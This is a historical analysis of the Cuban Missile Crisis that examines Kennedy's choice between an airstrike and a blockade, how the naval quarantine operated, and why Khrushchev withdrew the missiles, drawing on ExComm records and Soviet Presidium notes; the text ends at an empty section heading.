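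A wide strike would deal with those aircraft. On 20 October Taylor pointed out that the Il-28s were lined up in the open on their airfields, and McNamara had agreed two days earlier that Plan III would take only a day. But a larger attack would kill more people. McNamara estimated on 18 October that even the strikes then under discussion would kill at least several hundred Soviet citizens, and on 20 October he spoke of several thousand. He doubted that Khrushchev could leave that unanswered. He also thought that a strike of this size would probably set off an uprising or chaos in Cuba and lead to an American invasion.

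An invasion was the only military option that could keep the missiles out permanently. Robert Kennedy asked on the first evening what would stop the Soviets from rebuilding the sites six months after an airstrike. On 18 October, when photographs revealed the fixed sites for the longer-range R-14s, Taylor argued that aircraft could not stop construction because "you can't destroy a hole in the ground". The Chiefs then unanimously supported an invasion.

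An invasion would have been slow. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), McNamara told Kennedy on 21 October that the landings would begin seven days after the first airstrike. The Army and Marines would put 25,000 men ashore on the first day and have 90,000 there by the eighteenth day. Kennedy asked for measures to shorten the delay. Three days earlier, he had said that a long fight would give Khrushchev more reason to respond than a strike that was over in an afternoon.

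### General Sweeney's figure

On the morning of 21 October Kennedy questioned General Walter Sweeney, whose Tactical Air Command would have carried out much of the strike. One participant's later recollection in Time makes the strike sound nearly complete: Sweeney promised to destroy "the great majority" of the missiles but admitted that "there might be one or two or five left".

The records from October 21 cast doubt on whether an airstrike could destroy all the missiles. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), the planners assumed that about 48 missiles were on the island but had located only about 30. In the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, gave a figure of 90 per cent when Taylor asked about the chances of hitting the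 known targets. The numbers those notes attribute to Sweeney are for aircraft, as he wanted another 150 planes for the missiles, or 500 for the whole operation.

If LeMay meant that the strike would destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles, it would have destroyed 27 and left three, which fits the recollection of "one or two or five". It would also have left the 18 or so that nobody had found, so on the planners' assumptions it would have destroyed little more than half of the missiles in Cuba. McNamara had warned on 20 October that the strike would destroy two-thirds at best and that crews could fire some of the rest.

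The planners had overestimated the total, but even against Statsenko's 36 live missiles, 27 hits would have left at least nine.

The participant in *Time* also remembered knowing, when Sweeney answered, that Kennedy would choose the quarantine. But Kennedy had chosen it the day before. Sweeney's answer can only have confirmed the decision, though it probably made him less willing to reopen it.

The morning meeting expanded the strike that Kennedy was holding in reserve, ruling out the short, limited attack that had first attracted him. On 20 October he had ordered plans for an attack on only the missiles and their sites. The next day he told Sweeney and Taylor that if he ordered a strike, they would "do the whole job". The State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* lists the minimum targets as the missile sites, the airfields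 and whichever antiaircraft sites the pilots needed to destroy. Everyone present also agreed that military action must include invading and occupying Cuba.

### Notice or surprise?

A warning before a strike would have given Khrushchev a chance to withdraw and Soviet personnel a chance to leave, but it would also have given the missile crews time to hide the missiles or prepare to fire them. On 16 October Taylor thought the crews could pull the missiles under trees "almost at once". Two days later McCone argued that if Khrushchev answered a warning by declaring the sites Soviet bases, an attack on them would become a direct attack on the Soviet Union.

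An airstrike without warning would have done to Cuba what Japan did to the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941. McCone wrote on 17 October that Americans would have to live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment" for the indefinite future if they attacked without warning. He proposed giving 24 hours' notice, then launching a massive strike if Khrushchev did not remove the missiles. George Ball, the under secretary of state, recalled that the United States had tried Japanese leaders as war criminals for the same kind of attack.

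Robert Kennedy repeatedly argued against a surprise attack. On 18 October he said that Americans had spent 15 years fearing a Soviet first strike and insisting that they would never launch one, and now proposed to do it "to a small country". The next day he told the president's other advisers that a sneak attack was not in American traditions. He didn't oppose all use of force, though. On the first evening of the discussions he had wondered aloud whether it would be better to fight at once and "take our losses", and had raised the possibility of staging an incident as a pretext.

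Bundy saw little value in a token warning. He asked how much better it would look to historians if Washington gave Khrushchev 24 hours and then refused his request for a summit. Dillon accepted that notice might help with the allies, but only as preparation for an attack that would happen whatever Khrushchev replied.

Kennedy looked for a compromise. On 18 October he suggested revealing the missiles on a Friday and bombing them on Saturday, so that everyone would at least know why. According to the JFK Library's minutes of 20 October, he asked about giving Soviet personnel at least two hours to leave. Taylor said the armed forces could accept 24 hours' notice if it was politically worthwhile, but Kennedy doubted that more than seven hours had political value.

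Taylor's answer that a day's warning was tolerable weakens the case for complete surprise, because it suggests the missiles were somewhat harder to hide than he had claimed on 16 October. McNamara had already argued that crews equipped to move the missiles quickly would also have set them up more quickly. But a day's notice would have done little to meet Robert Kennedy's objection, because the attack would still have killed many people before Khrushchev had much chance to retreat.

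Announcing a blockade would kill no one and give Khrushchev more time to think, but it would also end any hope of surprise. Taylor therefore warned that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before crews hid them. Robert Kennedy agreed, but Theodore Sorensen, the president's adviser and speechwriter, disagreed because he thought the build-up would stop if Soviet ships respected the blockade. His argument covered missiles still at sea, but not the ones already in Cuba that concerned Taylor.

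Rusk asked Taylor whether the United States dared to attack missile sites that were already operational. Taylor replied that the missiles were less likely to be used during an attack than if the United States left them in place. He may have been right over several years, but in the following week an attack was the event most likely to make a Soviet crew fire.

On 18 October McNamara told Kennedy that all the strike plans assumed the enemy had no operational nuclear weapons, and that the planners would have to change them if it might have any. By 20 October Kennedy's briefers were calling some of the missiles operational and nobody could rule out warheads, so the planners could no longer rely on that assumption.

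### How the blockade became the first step

The blockade began as part of a rather weak proposal that would have left the missiles in Cuba. On 16 October McNamara suggested that the United States watch Cuba constantly, search ships for offensive weapons, and threaten a full nuclear strike on the Soviet Union if the missiles ever seemed about to launch. He admitted that this did not seem very acceptable, "but wait until you work on the others".

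Two days later, Thompson proposed a more ambitious blockade plan. He wanted to stop further weapons from reaching Cuba, demand that the Soviets dismantle those already there, keep watching the sites, and threaten to destroy the missiles if crews armed them. He doubted that Soviet ships would challenge a blockade aimed only at offensive weapons, particularly if it had a legal basis. He admitted that the United States would probably end up attacking anyway, but thought it would then be in a better position, with less danger of a major war.

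The obvious objection to the blockade was that construction could continue behind it. Robert Kennedy called it "a very slow death" and kept asking McNamara whether he would let the Soviets go on building. McNamara said that he would insist on the removal of the danger, but not that work had to stop the next day. This was a weak answer, and at the next morning's meeting Bundy made the same objection, saying that an airstrike would remove the missiles and a blockade would not.

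The supporters of a blockade disagreed about what should follow it. McNamara wanted talks, and expected that the United States would have to offer to withdraw its missiles from Turkey and Italy in return. On 20 October he argued that this course would cause the least trouble with allies and avoid a sudden move that might provoke the Soviets. He acknowledged that it would take a long time, cause serious political trouble at home and might make the United States look weaker. Dillon thought that Khrushchev would demand more in any negotiation than the United States could accept.

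McCone proposed a blockade with an ultimatum. If the Soviets did not dismantle the missiles within 72 hours, American aircraft would destroy them. This plan limited how long the missiles could threaten American cities and made clear how the blockade was supposed to lead to their removal. McNamara thought the plan was too risky. It would also have committed Kennedy to attacking at a particular hour, and Khrushchev would have known when to expect the bombers.

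Robert Kennedy proposed starting the blockade, waiting a short, unspecified time for the Soviet reaction, and then, if work on the missiles continued, telling the Soviets that the United States would destroy them. This would avoid a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor and keep the airstrike available. The president's decision that afternoon was close to this proposal. He expected to know within a day or two of starting a blockade whether the Soviets had stopped building.

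The choice depended partly on how the Soviets would react. On 18 October McCone asked the intelligence agencies to compare the effects of accepting the missiles, blockading Cuba and taking military action, from a strike on the missile sites to an invasion (*Memorandum by McCone, October 18*). In SNIE 11-19-62, the agencies did not expect the Soviets to use force to push their ships through a blockade. McNamara cited this prediction, the most important one for his proposal, on 20 October. Bohlen likewise thought the Soviets would limit themselves to political measures at the United Nations.

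Kennedy's advisers were much less sure how the Soviets would respond to a strike. McNamara expected "a very major response" that could lead to general war, while Thompson had suggested that Khrushchev would quickly destroy an American base in Turkey and then ask to talk. Acheson thought a quick strike on the missiles was less likely than the alternatives to provoke an extreme reaction. Kennedy expected pressure on Berlin after a strike, and possibly after a blockade too, so the danger to Berlin was not a clear reason to choose either. On 21 October he predicted that the Soviets would respond to his speech by speeding up work on the missiles and threatening to fire them if he attacked Cuba.

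### Who changed their minds?

Most of the advisers changed position during the week. The table draws on the CIA and on Naftali and Zelikow for 16 to 18 October, on Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) for 19 October, and on the JFK Library for the last two days.

| Adviser | 16–17 October | 18 October | 19 October | 20–21 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
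| McNamara | Outlined a blockade without endorsing it | Began by recommending an invasion, ended leaning towards a blockade | Blockade | Blockade, then talks |
| Bundy | Saw advantages in a small strike | No action, by midnight | Strike | Presented the strike plan |
| Rusk | Strike without prior negotiation | Approach to Khrushchev before any strike | Leaned towards a blockade | Blockade, with a strike as "chapter two" |
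| Robert Kennedy | Asked whether to fight at once | Blockade | Blockade as a first step | Blockade, then a strike if work continued |
| Taylor | Wide strike, but no invasion | Invasion | Strike | Strike |
| McCone | Strike after 24 hours' notice | Feared long negotiations | Strike | Blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum |
| Dillon | Blockade and demand, then a strike | Saw little use in talks | Strike | Blockade, then an attack unless the build-up stopped |
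| Ball | Blockade | Notice to Khrushchev before any strike | Undecided | Blockade |

The new photographs of 18 October initially pushed several of Kennedy's advisers towards heavier force, but by that night most of the group supported a blockade. Kennedy dictated that opinion had "obviously switched" during the day. But on 19 October, after a sleepless night, Bundy told the group that it was not serving the president well if it offered him only a blockade. Acheson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor joined him in supporting a strike.

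Taylor told the same meeting that choosing a blockade meant abandoning the airstrike. That afternoon, McNamara and others from the military side said that a strike could still follow if the blockade failed. Robert Kennedy quickly took up this idea. People who expected to need an airstrike could now support a blockade as the first step, and those who feared a strike could hope it would never be necessary. This made agreement much easier, although nobody had shown that a strike would still work after several days of camouflage.

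Kennedy's choice remained open until the next day. On the morning of 20 October, Taylor told the other Chiefs that the president might want to attack as early as the following morning, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*.

### Was the choice reasonable on what Kennedy knew?

Starting with a blockade was reasonable even if Kennedy expected to bomb Cuba later. His advisers told him that some missiles were already operational, and that an airstrike would miss a large share of them, kill Soviet soldiers and probably lead to an invasion. Waiting a few days would make these problems somewhat worse, but an immediate attack would not avoid them. If there was a fair chance that Khrushchev would back down under pressure, it made sense to find out before launching an attack that Kennedy could not reverse.

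Taylor's argument would have been much stronger a few weeks earlier, when no missile was ready to fire and a surprise attack might have found all of them. By 20 October the United States had lost most of that advantage, but it still had something to lose by waiting, as Kennedy acknowledged when he said that they might look back and wish they had acted earlier.

Uncertainty about whether warheads had reached Cuba did not clearly favour an airstrike or a blockade. If none had arrived, an airstrike was safer than it looked, but a blockade might also keep the missiles harmless, as Ball argued. Taylor replied that the Soviets could fly warheads in. Kennedy had to allow that the missiles might be armed, in which case even a few that survived an airstrike could destroy several American cities.

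Kennedy's advisers did not examine the two options as evenly as his conclusion might suggest. On 19 October they divided into two groups to prepare the competing plans, then spent about two hours criticising the blockade plan and not much more than half an hour on the strike. Nobody seems to have worked out in any detail how many missiles a strike could still hit after a week of blockade, although holding the strike in reserve depended on the answer.

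The supporters of the blockade also never agreed on how long to wait before attacking. Dillon said on 21 October that the United States would have to invade within a week unless the Soviets halted the build-up at once, while McNamara doubted that even an airstrike would be necessary in that time. Kennedy did not choose between them. When Taylor asked whether to keep the phrase "whatever steps are necessary" in the draft speech, Kennedy kept it so that he could go further if the blockade failed.

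## How did the quarantine work, step by step?

At 7 p.m. Washington time on 22 October, in his *Radio and Television Report to the American People*, Kennedy (1962) announced the quarantine as the first of seven "initial steps". The Navy would stop offensive weapons on their way to Cuba. American aircraft would watch the island more closely, and the armed forces would prepare for "any eventualities". He would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States. He had reinforced Guantanamo, the American naval base in eastern Cuba, and was taking the matter to the OAS and the United Nations. Finally, he called on Khrushchev to remove the missiles.

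Kennedy had decided the day before to blame Khrushchev by name. Thompson, the former ambassador to Moscow, thought this would make it harder for Khrushchev to reverse course but would also make him more likely to act. Kennedy also cut an invitation to a summit, because he did not want to seem to be seeking talks because of what Khrushchev had done.

### Why stop only offensive weapons?

Dillon and McCone wanted the quarantine to cover all military equipment from the start. According to the JFK Library's minutes of 21 October, Kennedy preferred to begin with offensive weapons only because he expected to know the Soviet reaction within 48 hours. He thought Soviet ships would probably turn back rather than submit to inspection. McNamara agreed that they should start with offensive weapons and extend the quarantine to all weapons later if Kennedy chose. A total blockade would remain possible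 after that.

If Kennedy had stopped all cargo on the first day, his next step would have been an attack. The short list of banned goods also set the quarantine apart from the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and on 22 October he told his advisers to stress that food and medicine could still get through.

Fuel was the obvious next item to ban. On 23 October McNamara told the ExComm that the quarantine would leave out petroleum at first, but that they should keep this under review (National Security Council, 1962). The minutes don't record a reason, but at the same meeting Kennedy asked McCone to estimate what a blockade that spared food and medicine would do to Cuba, and what a comparable blockade would do to Berlin. He was probably worried that the Soviets would copy in Berlin whatever he did in the Caribbean. A fuel ban would also have forced the Navy to stop Soviet tankers, which it could otherwise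 let pass.

McNamara could have added fuel to the list of prohibited cargo without a new proclamation, and on the night of 27 October the ExComm discussed doing so the next day.

### Preparing the law and the allies

Calling the operation a "quarantine" left its legal basis unsettled. Rusk thought the best basis was the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual defence agreement among the American states. Article 6 allowed members to agree on joint measures against a threat that fell short of an armed attack.

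Rusk did not want to rely on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which covers self-defence. According to the National Security Council (1962), he feared that it might give the Soviets a basis for attacking Turkey, because of the Jupiter missiles there. Robert Kennedy believed that the blockade would be illegal without OAS support, which required 14 votes. Rusk was less strict and argued that the old rules should not apply literally, because modern weapons had created a completely new situation.

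The order of the OAS and United Nations meetings mattered too. Martin, who ran Latin American affairs at the State Department, warned that going to the UN first would make the OAS much less useful. The Soviet Union also had a veto in the Security Council, and its ambassador, Valerian Zorin, was the Council's president that month.

On 23 October the OAS Council voted 19 to 0 for the American resolution. Uruguay abstained because its delegate had no instructions, and joined the others two days later. The resolution, sent to the United Nations in *Letter Dated 23 October 1962 from the Secretary-General* (Mora, 1962), called for the immediate withdrawal of the missiles and recommended that members take measures "including the use of armed force" to stop further military deliveries and to prevent the missiles already in Cuba from becoming an active threat. The second purpose went well beyond a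 quarantine, and Kennedy could have cited it to justify an airstrike.

Kennedy signed the proclamation that evening, after the OAS vote. But he had announced the quarantine the night before, and the Joint Chiefs had sent their commanders detailed plans 12 hours before he spoke. Losing the vote would have embarrassed him badly, but it probably would not have made him call back the ships.

One weakness in the legal argument was that the United Nations Charter allows regional bodies to deal with threats to peace but forbids them to take enforcement action without the Security Council's permission. Quincy Wright, a leading American scholar of international law, thought the quarantine was clearly illegal, according to Opinio Juris' *Remembering Abe Chayes on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012).

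Kennedy informed his main allies of his decision rather than asking for their views. On 22 October Acheson briefed President Charles de Gaulle of France and the NATO Council, while the American ambassadors in London and Bonn briefed Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer. CIA specialists were to accompany them to answer questions about the photographs. When Macmillan's first reply arrived, Kennedy remarked that it contained the best argument for doing nothing. Rusk told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, an hour before the speech.

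De Gaulle and Adenauer supported Kennedy. The Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, endorsed his account of the build-up but did not comment on the quarantine. Soviet aircraft needed to refuel on the way to Cuba, so other governments could help by denying them airfields. Kennedy had asked Ball to make sure that the aircraft could not use Dakar, in Senegal, and by 25 October Guinea had refused them landing and overflight rights, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

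### The grace period, the line and the rules

Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, had suggested a 24-hour grace period after the speech so that Moscow could tell its captains what to do if American ships stopped them. Kennedy allowed 39 hours, and the quarantine took effect at 10 a.m. Washington time on 24 October.

The delay let some ships through, but a shorter delay would not have stopped the most important one. The *Aleksandrovsk* reached the Cuban port of La Isabela with nuclear warheads on board at dawn on 23 October, less than 12 hours after Kennedy finished speaking. Dobbs (2008) drew this account from Soviet records in *One Minute To Midnight*.

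Twelve destroyers formed the quarantine line along an arc 500 nautical miles from Cape Maysi, the eastern tip of Cuba. This kept them out of range of the Il-28 bombers on the island. Cruisers, an antisubmarine carrier group and patrol aircraft from Bermuda and Puerto Rico supported the destroyers. Miro (1993), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962*, puts the line at 800 miles, but the positions in the Navy's report all lie about 500 miles from the cape.

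The rules for stopping a ship were also graduated. A destroyer would approach within sight of the ship but stay too far away for the ship to ram it. Its crew would order the ship to stop by flag, lamp, radio and loudspeaker, with a Russian speaker if necessary. If the ship kept going, they would fire across the ship's bow, and then at non-vital parts, while trying not to hurt anyone. Once the ship stopped, a boarding party would check the cargo against its papers.

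Under the proclamation, the captain of a ship with prohibited cargo could usually choose a destination outside Cuba. If the captain refused, the Navy would seize the ship and take it to Charleston, Fort Lauderdale or Puerto Rico. If the crew put up organised resistance, the Navy had orders to destroy the ship.

A few refusals by one Soviet captain could therefore have escalated an encounter from a flag signal to a sinking. Miro notes, however, that Kennedy and McNamara supervised the operation closely and applied the boarding order case by case.

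### The Soviet ships that turned back

In the best-known story of the crisis, Soviet missile ships sailed up to the American line on 24 October and stopped at the last moment. Rusk said that day that "we were eyeball to eyeball, and the other fellow just blinked". Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that two Soviet ships had come within a few miles of the line.

No such encounter took place. Dobbs found that orders to turn back went out to 16 missile-carrying ships at about 3 a.m. Washington time on 23 October, eight hours after Kennedy began his speech and 31 hours before the quarantine took effect. Khrushchev let five ships already near Cuba continue, including the *Aleksandrovsk*, as well as tankers and ships with non-military cargo. He ordered four submarines with nuclear torpedoes to stay near the line.

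The Navy had chosen the *Kimovsk* and the *Yuri Gagarin* as its first targets and expected to meet them on the morning of 24 October. By then both were more than 500 nautical miles from the line and heading home. The *Kimovsk* had been about 300 miles east of the future line when McNamara first mentioned it to the ExComm on 23 October, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*.

Kennedy did not know this when the quarantine began. The Navy's command centre had received an inconclusive report at about 9 a.m. that some ships had reversed course, and officers did not pass it to McNamara. Firmer news came at 10:40. Kennedy then ordered the carrier *Essex* to leave the *Kimovsk* alone and give the Soviet ships time to turn round, although they had done so more than a day earlier.

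The mistaken story began almost at once. At 5 p.m. that day, McCone dictated a note citing reports that the *Kimovsk* had turned around when a Navy vessel confronted it.

Khrushchev ordered ships to turn back in response to the quarantine announcement, before any American ship could stop them, so Kennedy had been right to expect him to avoid inspection. But Khrushchev may have been protecting secret missiles from capture, which Miro suggests was one constraint on Soviet choices at sea. His order was good evidence that he did not want a fight over the ships, but much weaker evidence that he would give up the missiles in Cuba.

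### The ships that went through

Once the missile ships had turned back, American officials had to decide whether to stop any ships. On the afternoon of 24 October, Ball argued against it because the Soviets had apparently recalled every ship that carried offensive weapons. Admiral Claude Ricketts, Anderson's deputy, replied that it would look bad to declare a blockade and then not intercept a ship. The group gradually accepted Ricketts's view. They also decided to photograph the departing ships and their deck cargo rather than chase them.

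The first Soviet ship to meet the Navy was a tanker, the *Bucharest*. Officers had passed the word not to let it through, but they lost contact with it overnight and found it on 25 October already inside the line. The destroyer *Gearing* challenged the tanker by lamp, and its crew identified the ship and reported that it carried only petroleum. Photographs showed no cargo on deck, and the Navy let it continue without boarding.

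That morning Kennedy ordered the Navy not to make a Soviet-bloc ship the first one it boarded, since Khrushchev seemed to want to avoid a direct confrontation. His officials told the Navy to find a ship from another country that same day, preferably a British one. The sudden change scattered the destroyers and caused some confusion. The *Pierce* approached what her crew thought was the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter, but the ship was the *Völkerfreundschaft*, an East German cruise ship. The Navy followed her for hours before letting her go.

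The *Marucla* was a convenient ship to board because the Soviets had chartered her but she did not fly their flag. A party from the *Pierce* and the *Joseph P. Kennedy* boarded her at 7:50 a.m. on 26 October, almost 46 hours after the quarantine began. Her recorded position was about 370 nautical miles from Cape Maysi, well inside the line. She carried sulphur, asbestos, newsprint, machine tools, car parts and 12 trucks. Her papers also listed "electro-measuring instruments", so the sailors opened one hold. They left after half an hour, and the ship was on her way to Havana by 10:20.

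The Navy's report mentions no other boarding before the Joint Chiefs halted boardings on 28 October. The quarantine therefore never caught a prohibited weapon. But boarding the *Marucla* showed, at little risk of a fight with the Soviet Union, that the Navy would search ships.

American officials also made it easier for Khrushchev to keep his ships away. When the Soviet government asked where its ships would be safe from interception, the Navy proposed to board ships only inside two overlapping circles, each with a radius of 500 miles, around Havana and Cape Maysi. On 26 October Khrushchev accepted a proposal from U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, to keep Soviet ships out of the interception area temporarily.

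One Soviet tanker, the *Groznyy*, was still approaching with crude oil and, in large cylinders on deck, what her crew said was ammonia. American aircraft and destroyers followed her until she reached the line at 4:30 a.m. on 28 October and stopped, a few hours before Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. This is the closest event in the Navy's report to the famous scene of Soviet ships stopping at the line, though it happened four days later and involved a tanker.

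### The pressure away from the line

The quarantine was only one of the American military moves that Soviet leaders could see. An hour before the speech, the Joint Chiefs raised American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, an increased state of readiness on a scale where 1 means war. They exempted forces in Europe, which took only precautionary measures. On 24 October the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles, went to DEFCON 2. It kept one in eight of its B-52s in the air with nuclear weapons, dispersed its B-47 bombers to 33 airfields and put more than 100 intercontinental missiles on alert. Miro adds that the head of the Strategic Air Command sent the order over open channels, presumably so that the Soviets would hear it.

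Meanwhile, the United States continued preparing to attack Cuba. By 23 October the strike force in the south-eastern United States had 448 fighter and attack aircraft. That day Kennedy told McNamara that he wanted the invasion forces fully ready within a week. On 27 October McNamara called up 14,215 air reservists, and a Marine brigade left the West Coast for the Panama Canal, where the Navy expected it on 5 November.

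Kennedy also kept the threat of a strike credible. Bundy told the National Security Council on 22 October not to reveal that an attack would miss some of the missiles, because Kennedy might still want to order one.

Low-level photography had a diplomatic and a military use. On 23 October, Kennedy approved about six flights to get the more persuasive pictures of the missile sites that his representatives urgently needed at the United Nations. The flights also showed the missile crews that the Americans had found them. But they put pilots within range of Cuban guns, so the ExComm had to plan for losses. The Joint Chiefs planned to strike one or all of the SA-2 sites within two hours of losing a reconnaissance plane to Soviet or Cuban fire. A full air attack could follow within 12 hours if the fighting grew. When a missile brought down a U-2 on 27 October, Kennedy held back the reprisal.

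The table sets out the measures Kennedy took and the ones he still had in reserve on 27 October.

| Step | What it signalled | Could Kennedy undo it? | What it left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 22 October | The United States had found the missiles and demanded their removal | Hardly, without an obvious retreat | Every weapon ashore or at sea |
| DEFCON 3 on 22 October, DEFCON 2 for bombers and missiles on 24 October | Readiness for nuclear war | Yes, but an accident or a Soviet misreading could come first | The sites in Cuba |
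| OAS vote, 23 October | Latin American support, including for force | Not alone, but he did not have to use all the authority it gave him | The missiles and the Soviet veto at the United Nations |
| Low-level flights, approved 23 October | The Americans knew where the sites were | Yes, unless someone shot down a plane | The missiles, and work on the sites |
| Quarantine of offensive weapons, 24 October | The Navy would turn back further missiles | Yes, by an order to the ships | Missiles ashore, fuel, other arms and air cargo |
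| Boarding of the *Marucla*, 26 October | The Navy would search ships, but not Soviet ones first | Yes, and the ship soon sailed on | The same as the quarantine |
| Strike and invasion preparations, throughout | He might remove the missiles by force | Yes, until he gave the order to attack | The missiles, until an attack began |
| Fuel ban, under discussion on 27 October | Cuba's economy would suffer next | Yes, though the Soviets might retaliate in Berlin | Missiles ashore |
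| Air quarantine, plan issued 27 October | Aircraft could not replace the ships | Yes, unless a pilot shot down a Soviet plane | Missiles ashore |
| Airstrike and invasion, in reserve | Persuasion had failed | No | Missiles the pilots missed, until troops found them |

Kennedy could stop most of the early steps with an order, but he could not take back the speech. He could lift the quarantine afterwards, but if he did so with the missiles still in Cuba, everyone would see that he had failed. McNamara had said on 21 October that the United States could not lift the blockade while the weapons remained.

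### What the quarantine could not do

The quarantine kept out the R-14 missiles, but it could not remove or disable the R-12s already ashore. Statsenko's crews could finish the R-12 launch sites with what they had.

The quarantine also left the air route open. Kennedy's proclamation covered aircraft as well as ships, but the Joint Chiefs held back the air quarantine when they issued their orders. On 22 October McNamara warned that some planes could carry nuclear weapons nonstop from the Soviet Union if they refuelled in flight. The next day he was still not ready to recommend intercepting them. Warheads were much easier to fly in than missiles, so the gap was serious if Washington hoped that no warheads had arrived yet.

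Kennedy's advisers knew from the start that the quarantine could not by itself remove the missiles already in Cuba. On 21 October, Kennedy insisted on an end to the missile capability there, and McNamara replied that this would require an invasion. Kennedy answered that he meant dismantling the missiles. The next day he asked what the United States should do if work on them continued, and hoped to settle the question on 23 October. Three days later he was still warning publicly that the work must stop.

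Adding fuel to the list of banned goods would have hurt Cuba, but probably over weeks, and it would not have stopped a missile crew from firing. An air quarantine would have closed another route into the island without affecting the weapons already there. Unless the United States attacked, the missiles would leave only if Khrushchev ordered them out.

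## Why did Khrushchev withdraw the missiles?

The quarantine was only part of the reason. Kennedy's announcement of it led Khrushchev to recall his missile ships, and by 25 October, a day after it took effect, he was willing in principle to give up the R-12 missiles if the United States promised not to attack Cuba. But his crews kept working on the sites, and on 27 October, doubting that Kennedy would attack, he increased his demands. He agreed to withdraw the missiles the next day, after Kennedy had offered the promise in writing and Robert Kennedy had given the Soviet ambassador a warning and a secret assurance about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

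The best evidence for Khrushchev's decisions comes from notes that two officials, Vladimir Malin and Aleksei Serov, took at meetings of the Presidium, the committee of Communist Party leaders that Khrushchev chaired. Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, thinks historians are unlikely to find anything closer to a Soviet equivalent of Kennedy's tapes. But the notes are much less detailed than the tapes, often with a line or less for each speaker, and they contain more conclusions than reasons.

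### From the recall of the ships to the first offer

The Presidium met at 10 p.m. Moscow time on 22 October, four hours before Kennedy's speech. Its members knew that Kennedy was about to speak on Cuba, but not what he would announce. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), Khrushchev told them that he did not want a war and had only meant to "intimidate and restrain" the United States over Cuba. He feared that an American attack would draw a Soviet response and grow into a large war. They discussed letting Soviet troops use short-range nuclear weapons against an American landing, but Malinovsky, the defence minister, advised waiting until they knew more.

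In *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962*, Fursenko credits Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member of the Presidium, with calming Khrushchev and discrediting Malinovsky that night. Malinovsky appears less aggressive in Malin's notes than in Fursenko's account. He doubted that the Americans could attack at once and suspected Kennedy's speech was an election stunt.

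The meeting resumed at 10 a.m. on 23 October, when Khrushchev had the text of the speech. The Presidium then recalled ships that had not yet reached Cuba. The leaders were already calling the operation half successful and saying they could send weapons again later. Yet in a letter to Kennedy that week, after the recall, Khrushchev insisted that Soviet captains would not obey the American navy and threatened to take measures to protect their rights.

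Khrushchev recalled the ships on 23 October, so he cannot have been reacting to the US Navy's harassment of his submarines near the quarantine line on 24 October. George, writing in 1971 without the Soviet records, thought this harassment was probably the reason.

On 25 October Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Americans wanted the missile sites dismantled and that "perhaps this will need to be done", according to Serov's notes, published as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962). He denied that this would be capitulation, "because if we fire, they will also fire". In return, he wanted firm guarantees that the United States would not attack Cuba. He suggested removing the R-12s and leaving "the other missiles", apparently the shorter-range ones, since the R-14s had never arrived. He argued that the Soviet Union could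 still strike the United States from its own territory and that the trade would protect Cuba for another two or three years.

Everyone present supported Khrushchev. According to Malin's notes of the meeting, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), he was also willing to let United Nations inspectors verify the dismantling.

This was before the Navy had boarded any ship and two days before Robert Kennedy's warning. Khrushchev also said the Americans were threatening an economic blockade but would not attack Cuba. He may have meant they would not attack once he had made the trade. If he meant it as a prediction, he was considering withdrawal without expecting an invasion in the next few days. He was not yet in a hurry, since he set no date for the offer and did not order work on the sites to stop.

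### The letters of 26 and 27 October

Khrushchev's first offer reached Washington in a letter at about 6 p.m. on 26 October. In *Thirteen Days: A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Robert Kennedy describes the letter as long and emotional but not incoherent. Khrushchev compared himself and President Kennedy to two men pulling on the ends of a knotted rope, who might tighten the knot until neither could untie it. He proposed to send no more weapons to Cuba and to withdraw or destroy those already there if the president lifted the quarantine and agreed not to invade.

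This summary by Robert Kennedy makes the offer sound firmer than it was. In the passage he quotes, Khrushchev wrote only that American assurances would make the removal of the missile sites "an entirely different question". The commentary in *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* also calls the proposal vague.

American officials had another reason to take Khrushchev's letter seriously. That afternoon John Scali, a reporter for ABC, told them that Aleksandr Fomin, a counsellor at the Soviet embassy whose real name was Feklisov, had suggested the same exchange, with UN inspection. According to *KGB documents*, Feklisov later said that the Kremlin had not sent him and that the proposal had come from Scali, who vigorously denied it. Kennedy's advisers may therefore have interpreted the letter partly on the basis of a conversation that Moscow had not authorised.

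The second letter, which Moscow radio was to broadcast at 10 a.m. Washington time on 27 October, demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. The letter confused the ExComm. Some members wondered whether hardliners had overruled Khrushchev, and Robert Kennedy later wrote that the Soviet foreign ministry, and "obviously" not Khrushchev, had written it.

In fact, Khrushchev dictated it. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) records that he told the Presidium that day that he did not think the Americans would attack, although nobody could guarantee it. He thought they had planned to settle accounts with Cuba but had changed their minds. He still wanted to remove the R-12s and warned his colleagues against being obstinate. But if the Soviet Union could also get rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan,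 he said, it would "end up victorious". The Soviets later dropped the demand about Pakistan.

George had suggested something similar to this in 1971, that Khrushchev might have raised his demands to see whether Kennedy would concede more. Soviet officials had been comparing Cuba with Turkey since 23 October, and on 25 October the American columnist Walter Lippmann publicly proposed trading the two sets of missiles. Khrushchev could easily have taken the column for a hint from the administration, though Malin did not mention it in his notes.

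### What did Kennedy offer?

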